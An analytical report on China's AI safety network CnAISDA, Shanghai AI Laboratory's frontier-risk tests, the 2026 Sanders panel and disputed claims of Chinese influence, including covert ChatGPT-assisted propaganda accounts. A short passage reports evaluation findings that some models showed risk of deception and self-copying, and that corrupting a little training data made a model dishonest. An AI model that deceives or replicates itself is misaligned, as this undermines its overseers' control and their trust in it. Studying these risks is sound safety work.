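Unlike Concordia AI, which can advise Chinese officials but can't speak for China, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) claims to speak for the country. Its website described its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration with AI security research institutions around the world", according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Eight institutions launched CnAISDA on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit's official programme called it the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

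China had also sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to Paris as Xi's special envoy. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, an attendee's account, says that his delegation kept a low profile and that the new network was one of the main points of interest on the Chinese side.

### Eight members and no staff of its own

CnAISDA has eight members. Three of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, have co-hosted IDAIS meetings. Two others, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), come under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The remaining members are Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

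CCID is an unusual member of CnAISDA because it had previously played only a small part in international AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including China's semiconductor association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that CCID may provide administrative support or represent industrial development among members who mostly care about safety. CCID also provides services to the military industry, which is likely to concern American partners.

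CnAISDA announced no director at its launch, and its website listed ten experts without giving their roles. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a convener of IDAIS; Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet; Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; Wei Kai of CAICT; Xu Wei of Tsinghua; and Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation. Fu Ying, of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, became its main public spokesperson even though the website did not mention her.

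The British and American institutes started as new government organizations with their own experts, who test models for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. Britain gave its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA in June 2025. Its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's, and its website was only in English.

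Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organizations, so China's choice of a network was not unusual. CnAISDA differed more in its function, which was mainly to represent China abroad, and it had no visible role in testing models at home. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

### How the scholars won official backing

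Singer and colleagues based their history of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They describe a small group of well-connected scholars who adapted an idea from abroad into a form their government could accept.

The idea for CnAISDA came from the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China to despite loud objections. The British and American governments announced the first two safety institutes there, and some of the Chinese scholars began to want one of their own. Several of them already knew Western colleagues through the first IDAIS meeting, and in May 2023 Chinese scientists had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI.

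The proposal became public in June 2024 at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing. Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist who campaigns on AI risk, made comments on a panel that led several Chinese speakers to express enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. A month later, the Party called for a system to oversee AI safety, which gave the scholars an official goal to cite. However, the Party's explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, not loss of control.

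Rival groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is the translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. Yet neither the separate Beijing safety institute that Zeng directs nor a similar group in Shanghai was among the eight members. The government avoided choosing a single winner by making a network of established institutions.

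Sheehan describes what may be the most important step toward CnAISDA's creation. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and China didn't want to be left out. Foreign contacts in AI policy told the Chinese that they would need their own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Scholars who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one. While officials argued over who would own it, the network's ten members met in San Francisco that November without China, although some Chinese experts attended individual sessions.

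Foreign contacts therefore gave the scholars a model to copy and, more usefully, an argument for officials who did not share their fears. An official could doubt that AI would ever escape human control and still dislike other countries discussing AI safety without China. If Sheehan's account is right, this is one of the clearest cases in this field of foreign contact helping to bring about a government decision.

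The account has gaps, though. Sheehan doesn't identify the foreign contacts, who may have been officials from other governments rather than brokers. DigiChina reported in February 2025 that observers still disagreed about why China had been absent from San Francisco. One theory was that Chinese officials delayed because they feared announcing an institute and then receiving no invitation. The scholars interviewed for the Carnegie study also had reason to remember their own role as larger than it was. Guest, one of the study's writers, had advised organizers on running dialogues with China, so he is inclined to think such contacts matter.

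The decision also required little of the government, which allowed existing institutions to use a common name and seems to have given them no new money or powers.

### Who is speaking for whom

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support" but did not say which agency provided it. According to AI Frontiers, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's powerful economic planning agency, later confirmed the support publicly. By 2026 Sheehan had heard that CnAISDA came under the NDRC without formally being part of the government. This arrangement is plausible because the NDRC coordinates AI policy among the ministries. But the NDRC also leads China's plan to spread AI through the economy, so it has strong reasons to favour development.

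Official backing is useful to everyone who deals with CnAISDA. A foreign institute can write to Tsinghua without seeming to bypass Beijing, and a Chinese researcher can more easily justify attending a CnAISDA meeting than one run by a foreign non-profit. But official backing also makes it harder to know whose opinion a speaker is giving. In 2024 Yao told an audience in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", which was plainly his own view. When he opened a CnAISDA workshop in July 2026, he listed three main risks from frontier AI: misuse, loss of control over long periods and "cognitive erosion". A foreign guest could not easily tell whether this list was Yao's own, the network's or one that an official had approved.

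Fu's newspaper article about the launch presents the same difficulty. She defended open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, arguing that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Yoshua Bengio had warned that releasing powerful models this way could lead to catastrophe. Many independent researchers agree with Fu, but her argument also suits China, home to many of the leading open-source developers. CnAISDA's founding document, meanwhile, says the world must be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which is hard to do once people have downloaded them.

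The founding document is also slightly bolder in English than in Chinese. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version asks for early warning (预警) about such systems but mentions no thresholds. The difference may be a translator's choice, but it matters because a developer can be shown to have crossed a threshold.

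In Sheehan's view, the people in Chinese AI policy who are best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to do so. CnAISDA's scholars mostly belong to the first group. They can explain Chinese policy and bring ideas back to China, but they may not be able to make commitments on a ministry's behalf.

### A seat in global rule-making or an opening for safety

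On one reading, Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly so that China could help write international rules for AI. The timing fits, since the scholars made their case while China was trying to enter the international network. The Paris launch and the English-only website fit too. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the scholars, think the government probably supported CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in global governance.

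China's later actions strengthen this reading. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding countries including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. The Chinese premier had announced his government's support for the project a year earlier, while CnAISDA has received no comparable support.

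China's binding AI rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose standards body has a new working group on AI safety. If China's leaders wanted CnAISDA to restrain Chinese developers, they would presumably have given it a part in that work. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, a calmer view than Yao's.

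The other reading is that CnAISDA reflects real concern about AI safety. Yao and Zeng were warning about catastrophic AI before China had an institute to promote, and Xue chaired the expert committee that called in 2021 for AI always to remain under human control. CnAISDA gave them a formal platform. Its founding document calls for scientific agreement on red lines and mentions existential risk, whereas France and India had announced their institutes a month earlier without discussing loss of control. A government that wanted only a seat in international discussions could have followed their example and approved a blander text.

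MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites CnAISDA as one of those signals. MIRI, an American research institute, has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so it is unlikely to praise a safety body lightly. But it also wants an international agreement to stop such systems, which would need China's willing participation, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs there.

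The two readings can both be true, because officials and scholars may support the same organization for different reasons. Those reasons would conflict if a safety measure threatened to slow down a Chinese developer. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues proposed judging the network's early influence by whether Chinese leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety at that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, and whether concrete commitments followed.

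The result was weak. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resembled those of the Seoul summit. At the conference, companies renewed these commitments under CnAISDA's name and added slightly more about frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign the new version. The three writers concluded in their follow-up for AI Frontiers that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action on global risks. The evidence gives more reason for optimism about the scholars than about the government.

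### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and the British software

The best technical evidence of convergence comes from a CnAISDA member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For the first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), its researchers tested 18 models, three of them in two modes, using the framework the lab wrote with Concordia AI.

For each danger, the researchers asked where someone might deploy the model, who might misuse it (or whether the model itself might be the threat), and what abilities the harm would require. They then tested the models and placed each in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers may release a green model with routine monitoring, while a yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. Developers must suspend development or release of a red model until they have reduced the risk.

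No model reached the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and for AI research without human control. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were yellow for deception or for copying themselves to other machines. Most models were yellow for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also yellow for biological and chemical dangers. Safety scores in several areas gradually fell as developers released newer models.

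The February 2026 update tested 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. In one experiment, corrupting only 1–5% of the training data made a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. For agents that collect their own memories and tools, safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection against bad habits.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the laboratory's work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in both the risks it studied and the methods it used. The laboratory also used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, as AI Frontiers points out, but in a limited role. The July report describes using it for two sets of general tasks: 307 programming-contest problems and 165 questions that require skills such as web browsing and handling files. These tasks measure how capable a model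 is rather than how dangerous it is. The researchers ran most of their general tests on another platform, OpenCompass.

Inspect is also open-source, so the laboratory could download it without meeting anyone from London. It could likewise use the work of METR, an American evaluation group whose figures the 2026 update cites, without meeting anyone there. This borrowing shows that Chinese researchers follow Western safety research and find it good enough to use, but not that a broker introduced them to it.

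Concordia AI has a better claim to influence because it co-wrote the framework. IDAIS's claim is more mixed. Its Beijing and Venice statements were public before the tests, but its Shanghai meeting was in the same month that the laboratory published its results, too late to have shaped them. The July report names only the laboratory as its author, not CnAISDA.

Other members have also kept publishing under their own names. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of frontier-risk tests from Zeng's Beijing institute and the Institute of Automation, and CnAISDA is not among the listed affiliations.

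Shared software could still be useful later, whoever introduced it, because two institutes that run the same test in the same way can check each other's methods and compare scores without handing over a model.

### Meetings, publications and the American institute

By October 2026, CnAISDA had held well-attended events but had published no known research report in its own name. There was no public sign that it had gained its own staff or budget, or that the international network had admitted China.

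CnAISDA's most substantial recent meeting was a closed workshop in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. They included science officials from foreign embassies and members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a scale for judging how mature an organization's safety measures are.

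The participants also discussed whether countries could recognize each other's safety standards and what role safety institutes should have, both sensible subjects for a body in CnAISDA's position. But the Tsinghua account doesn't name the foreign institutions or report any agreement, so the workshop is evidence only of contact.

The American safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. No public record shows CAISI dealing with CnAISDA. The Americans at the workshop were unnamed, so their attendance doesn't establish any such contact. One obstacle is that Washington put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers, in March 2025. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but it is unclear when a conversation about technical work becomes a transfer, and that uncertainty is enough to make a cautious official stay away.

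Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls CAISI the US government's largest source of expertise in testing frontier models, but an awkward diplomatic partner because its assessments of Chinese models can become political. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Its staff have little to gain at home from building ties with a Chinese network.

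Even if CAISI were willing to cooperate, nobody at CnAISDA could order a Chinese company to submit a model for testing. Asia Society concludes that Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. The British institute has approached several Chinese institutions directly, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A foreign institute that wants to compare results will probably get further by writing to the Shanghai AI Laboratory and copying CnAISDA to avoid surprising anyone in Beijing.

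## The Sanders panel of April 2026 and the charge of Chinese influence

Two of CnAISDA's leading figures, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, spoke by video at an event in the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had invited them to discuss whether AI threatens human survival. Six weeks later, another senator cited the event when he asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on American AI policy.

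Brokers have good reason to care whether that charge was fair. Like Sanders, they put Chinese experts in front of Americans who can affect policy, though mostly in private rather than in public as he did.

### What the panel discussed

The event lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch it live. Sanders sat with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), Zeng and Xue joined at 7 a.m. Beijing time. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that most of the audience in the room were congressional staff and progressive activists.

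Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains a full transcript of the panel. Tegmark and Krueger were the most pessimistic speakers. Tegmark put the risk that unregulated AI ends civilization at well over 20%, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acts.

Zeng agreed that the danger was real. He said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement against building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every task, because nobody has evidence that it can be kept safe or a practical method for doing so. He also worried that people trust today's systems too much because they think the systems understand them. His institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human precedent for every one, so he called AI "a mirror". Unlike Krueger, he thought that in the long run a superintelligence might turn out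 to be altruistic if people first learned to treat other species better.

Zeng also argued that perfectly safe AI may be mathematically impossible, citing the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of proof. Their theorems support this less firmly than he suggested, because they rule out a general method that settles every case but not proofs about a particular system.

Xue talked mostly about policy. He called international efforts on AI risk fragmented, and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the slow pace of rule-making and rivalry between governments. He said China writes rules quickly and corrects them later, has officials work with companies, and avoids heavy punishment unless the public is in clear danger. He conceded that the system still had "weaknesses and problems here and there".

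Xue's most quoted remarks came near the end. He called the US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative", saying that companies everywhere are competing to build the best safe and reliable model. He accepted that the two countries are geopolitical rivals but wanted "safe zones" where their scientists could develop safety standards and technology together. He also asked both countries to help poorer ones get access to AI.

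Neither Chinese speaker mentioned American export controls or limits on data centres. Sanders brought up data centres himself, first to show how much companies were spending and later as an example of people demanding a say.

Xue also didn't mention political censorship, which an American audience would have wanted to hear about. When Sanders asked about protecting children, Xue said recent Chinese rules were meant to make online information accurate and true, and nobody on the panel asked him about censorship. Brian Tse of Concordia AI had been similarly discreet in his podcast interview.

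### The speakers' posts and the invitation

Both Chinese speakers advise their government. Xue chairs the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology backs, and Zeng is a member. Sanders mentioned both posts when he introduced the panel, along with Xue's fellowship at Brookings and Zeng's seat on a United Nations advisory board.

However, Sanders did not say that Xue is also a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. He should have, because viewers would want to weigh that tie. Zeng made this omission worse by saying that all four speakers came from science and science policy and that scientists must keep "a very independent role". A scientist who advises the state can still speak honestly, but he isn't independent of it.

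It is not publicly known who suggested the two men. Xue thanked Sanders for inviting him. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue directs, also credits Sanders with convening and chairing the event. Neither account mentions a broker.

Tegmark or Krueger may have made the introduction, but this is a guess based on their acquaintance with Zeng. Tegmark and Zeng both signed the first IDAIS statement, in Oxford in 2023. Krueger initiated that year's one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, and the Center for AI Safety lists Zeng as a signatory. Sanders's staff could also have found the speakers without help, since both are well known and have briefed the UN Security Council.

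### The attacks and the replies

Most critics attacked the event before anyone had spoken, so they were objecting to the guest list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute quoted by Fox News, said he respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated. He objected to discussing them with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party". Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, pointed to Tsinghua's ties to the Party. He also complained that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus and had restricted the founders from leaving China during its review. He argued, in effect, that Americans should not give China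 a say in their AI policy while China was shutting American companies out.

Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence technology company Palantir, said that China was "desperate to use the left" to hold America back, and that it was hard to tell whether the left was on China's side or merely naive.

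Bessent objected to who writes the rules, although a panel of four academics had no power to write them. Harrigan wanted reciprocity, which is a reasonable request in any exchange with China. Only Lonsdale alleged that Beijing was using Americans for its own ends, and he offered no evidence about this event.

Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quotes him as adding that competition with China did not rule out working together to make AI safe. His reply answers people who think contact is improper in itself, but it doesn't fully answer Bessent, because a president who meets Xi is bargaining for the United States, while Sanders had asked Xi's advisers for their opinions.

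Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and tries to interest conservatives in AI safety, took a position between the two. He called the Chinese Communist Party an adversary but did not argue against talking to China, which he said the government must do "from a position of strength", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

After the event, a *Washington Post* editorial continued the criticism, calling Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue. Just before they met, Sanders recalled his panel's warnings in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* and urged the presidents to let scientists share technical information and develop red lines. He did not claim that the panel had put AI on their agenda, and it can't have done so alone, because he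 had told the audience on 29 April that he had already read about the plan in the newspaper.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three "vectors"

The most detailed version of the charge appeared on 18 May in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute advocates US leadership in computing infrastructure, including AI data centres. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter at the Treasury and, before that, director of public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital-asset and AI infrastructure company. Both jobs, which he lists in his biography, left him with loyalties that bear on the panel and the data centres, though they don't make his evidence wrong.

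Lyman argues that foreign influence reaches the American debate by three routes, which he calls vectors:

1. State media. In October 2025 the Chinese broadcaster CGTN blamed data centres for rising American energy prices. *China Daily* and *Global Times* published critical articles in March and April 2026, while Russia's RT promoted campaigns for bans in four states. Meanwhile, the Chinese government pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres.
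2. The Singham network. Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American who lives in Shanghai, funds a group of left-wing non-profits and media outlets. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that they coordinated their work and closely followed Chinese government positions. One of them, the research institute Tricontinental, has argued against American chip controls since 2021. Singham's wife co-founded the anti-war group CodePink, which attacked AI data centres in January 2026 and has received about a quarter of its budget from the network.
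3. Foreign billionaires. Charities founded by Hansjörg Wyss of Switzerland and Alan Parker of Britain support American advocacy groups. Several of their grantees signed a December 2025 letter, with more than 230 signatories in all, that demanded a national halt to new data centres. In 2024, for example, the Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 to the educational arm of one signatory, Americans for Financial Reform.

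The state-media articles are real, and it is fair to call them hypocritical. The outlets publish this propaganda under their own names, so readers can discount it. Lyman gives no figures for how many Americans saw the articles.

The evidence on the Singham network is more serious, because the money comes from a man in Shanghai and, according to the *Times*, members interviewed each other without disclosing their ties. But it doesn't show that Beijing pays or directs him. Lyman relies on an Indian police charge sheet that called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" of a related network in India. In his conclusion, he describes the payments as "judicially identified" as Chinese, but a charge sheet is a police accusation, not a court's finding. Lyman also acknowledges that no organization in the network has faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which he attributes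 to a government choice rather than a lack of evidence.

The third vector has very little to do with China. Wyss and Parker are European, and the more than $2 billion that Lyman attributes to six foreign-tied charities supported many causes, including climate campaigns. More narrowly, he cites $39 million in foreign donations to 12 groups opposed to data centres. His link to China is that Parker's Oak Foundation funded environmental groups working to reduce emissions from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas building programme. A British donor's funding of environmental work connected to China is not evidence that Beijing paid for campaigns in Virginia.

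Lyman also finds the timing suspicious. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill for a moratorium on data centres 107 days after the coalition's letter, and he thinks spontaneous grassroots opposition seldom moves that efficiently. He may be right, but coordination between American campaigners and sympathetic politicians is ordinary lobbying, and would be foreign influence only if a foreigner were directing it.

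### Was the panel the "culmination" of a campaign?

Lyman calls the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" carried out through all three vectors. To support this, he would need to connect at least one of them to the invitation, but he doesn't show that a Chinese outlet, Singham or a European foundation proposed the event, paid for it or chose its speakers. He himself writes that Sanders invited the speakers. It is also odd that he never names Tegmark or Krueger, who made up half the panel, since his claim implies that they helped complete a foreign operation.

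His evidence about the Chinese speakers consists of their appearances in state media. Zeng wrote an article for *China Daily* in 2022 and was the subject of a CGTN programme in May 2025. *Global Times* has published him on AI at least four times since 2023. *China Daily* and *Global Times* featured Xue at least six times in 2024 and 2025. This suggests that the Chinese authorities are comfortable with both men. But these appearances concerned AI governance, ethics and chip controls rather than American data centres, and state media would naturally feature China's best-known experts on AI policy.

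Lyman comes closest to connecting state media with the panel when he discusses an interview that CGTN broadcast on 20 February 2025. According to CGTN's summary, Xue argued that American chip restrictions had driven Chinese companies to innovate. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says the interview took place "less than three months" before the panel, and elsewhere says Xue delivered the same message in the Senate "two months later". The actual gap was fourteen months. Misreading the year may have been an innocent mistake, but it makes two separate appearances look like a sequence. The claim about the message is also wrong, because Xue said nothing about chip restrictions at the panel.

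Sanders had called for a moratorium in December and introduced his bill in March, a month before the Chinese speakers took part in the panel, so the order of events also doesn't fit the idea that they drew him into the cause. Beijing may well have been pleased by the panel, as it might be by any American senator who calls for cooperation. But Zeng's position is less convenient for a government that wants China to catch up, since a halt to superintelligence would also bind Chinese developers.

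Lyman writes that "none of this is hidden" and leaves it to investigators to establish whether the three vectors formally coordinate. Both statements are sensible, but they mean that no one is known to be running the "campaign" he describes.

One of his recommendations is that Congress require non-profits that engage in policy advocacy to disclose their foreign funding. This would do honest brokers little harm. Brookings already names the foreign foundation that funds its dialogue with Tsinghua, and a broker that did the same could point to its disclosure when a hostile report appeared.

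### The covert accounts and how few people saw them

OpenAI's report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) provides better evidence of a real influence operation. OpenAI had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". The users were probably a social-media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and used virtual private networks to hide their location, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. They asked for English comments in the voices of invented Americans, and for comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Fake accounts then posted this material on X next to links to genuine news stories about an electricity auction. The team's other work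 included insulting Chinese dissidents abroad and writing guides to keeping fake Facebook accounts from being caught.

The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", mostly attacked American tariffs and technological dominance. Its users asked ChatGPT for cartoons of Trump and told it to leave Xi out. One user described the accounts he ran as a "water army" (水军), the Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users' vocabulary suggested a connection to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them. Accounts in the same network on X also spread false claims that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

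This is an influence operation by any reasonable definition, but it was not successful. OpenAI put it in Category One of the Breakout Scale, a measure of how far an operation spreads, meaning it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of reaching a wider public. Most posts got little or no visible response. OpenAI does not say how many accounts or posts the operation had in total.

On 27 August X announced that its safety team had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Only 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that X thought could manipulate the debate, which it described as legitimate. X did not say who ran the accounts, how many people saw the posts or what the rest of the accounts were doing.

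Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched a database of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. X had apparently suspended each account after two or three posts. Linvill's search would have missed any posts without the hashtag. Some of the posts he found had already appeared in OpenAI's report, and he thought the two cases were clearly connected. OpenAI and X therefore probably discovered much of the same operation, rather than two separate ones.

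DiResta, who spent years studying foreign influence networks at Stanford, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that a platform's own data, such as login patterns and internet addresses, may show that someone ran a network from China. The data don't always show who was in charge or whether the government gave the orders. In one set of six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the 2022 American elections, about 84% of more than 700,000 tweets received no likes. She stresses that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", though she thinks platforms are right to remove failed operations too.

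Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, advises caution because OpenAI and X both have a stake in data centres. He said every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with an interest in building them. OpenAI's stake makes its finding that almost nobody saw the posts more believable, since a company looking for an excuse to dismiss its critics would be unlikely to volunteer it.

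Americans also had many reasons of their own to oppose data centres. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61% opposed new ones in their area, up 12 percentage points from its February and March survey, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data centre construction in the state and said China had nothing to do with his decision. He was responding to constituents and to demand for power that was five times what the state could supply.

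OpenAI reports nothing about Sanders's panel, its speakers or any AI safety organization. The posts Linvill found were about electricity prices, and the accounts stopped posting them three months before the panel met. There is good evidence that covert Chinese accounts tried to join the debate over data centres, but none so far that they were connected to the panel.

### What members of Congress asked for

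The same month as the panel, two Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, asked the Internal Revenue Service to examine the tax-exempt status of organizations in the Singham network. Smith leads the House tax-writing committee, and Moolenaar leads the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their committees also sent inquiries to three of the organizations, the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, these requests concerned Singham's money and his ties to the Party, not AI safety.

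Moolenaar later said of OpenAI's findings that the Party used united front organizations to divide Americans, according to the Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates*. He also distinguished state media's open articles on data centres from "more disguised methods". The Bitcoin Policy Institute did not make this distinction when it discussed the panel, though it might have been useful.

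Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche on 10 June to ask for an investigation of foreign efforts to manipulate policy and public opinion on data centres (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). Fox News reports that he wanted the Justice Department to look for possible violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act by groups that Singham and his wife support.

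According to New Kerala's *US Senator Tom Cotton Demands Probe Into China-Linked AI Campaign* (2026), Cotton also referred to Sanders's event and drew attention to two of its four panellists. His letter thus put a public discussion in the same request as a donor network suspected of breaking the law. To pursue that part of the letter, the department would need evidence that someone had organized the event on behalf of a foreign principal.

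Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also wrote in June to ask the FBI and White House advisers to brief lawmakers on alleged propaganda by China, Russia and Iran against American data centres. His committee cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. The estimate covers opposition from every source and doesn't measure how much of it was foreign.

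Press coverage of these letters mentions the Singham network, data-centre campaigns and, in Cotton's case, the panel. It names none of the brokers, such as Concordia AI, IDAIS or the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. They still have reason to be nervous, because Cotton's letter shows how easily a meeting with Chinese scholars can be used to support a charge of Chinese influence.

Sanders planned another briefing on AI risk for 16 September, this time private and open to senators of both parties. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* names Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and the American researcher Ajeya Cotra as the planned speakers, and none of them works at a Chinese institution. Sanders may have left Chinese experts out because of the attacks in April, or because he wanted Republicans to come.

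### An American campaign about the Chinese threat

Like China's operators, an American social-media campaign hid its sponsor, Build American AI. The group is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a political fund-raising group that supports the AI industry. In May the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* that marketing agencies were offering social-media personalities deals to spread the group's message that China's technological rise is a threat. The agencies had offered Lorenz money too. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, cites deals of $5,000 for a single TikTok video.

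The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) condemns the campaign for using undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram. The group is a critic of the industry, and the report's title names the companies it says funded the network. If that is right, the backers include Andreessen's investment firm and Palantir, which Lonsdale co-founded. A few days earlier, both men had publicly warned of Chinese influence on the panel.

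Viewers should know when someone is being paid to argue that China is dangerous, though Americans are entitled to make that argument and many do so sincerely and without pay. Build American AI has far more money than Data Center Bandwagon appears to have had. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that by late August Build American AI held about $50 million in cash and was starting an advertising campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

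### A fair test

An accusation of foreign influence should answer four questions. Did someone hide who was behind the activity? Did a foreign government direct it? Did foreign money pay for it? And did the people involved pretend to be someone else? Applied to the cases here, the public evidence looks like this:

| Case | Hidden sponsor? | Chinese state direction? | Chinese state money? | False identity? |
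|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders panel | No; Sanders hosted it openly | None shown | None shown | No |
| Chinese state media | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singham network | In part; some ties went undisclosed | Alleged, not proved | Alleged, not proved | None shown |
| Data Center Bandwagon | Yes | Probably, through a contractor | Probably | Yes |
| Build American AI's paid videos | Yes, by *Wired*'s account | No sign of any | No sign of any | No, but viewers did not know of the payment |

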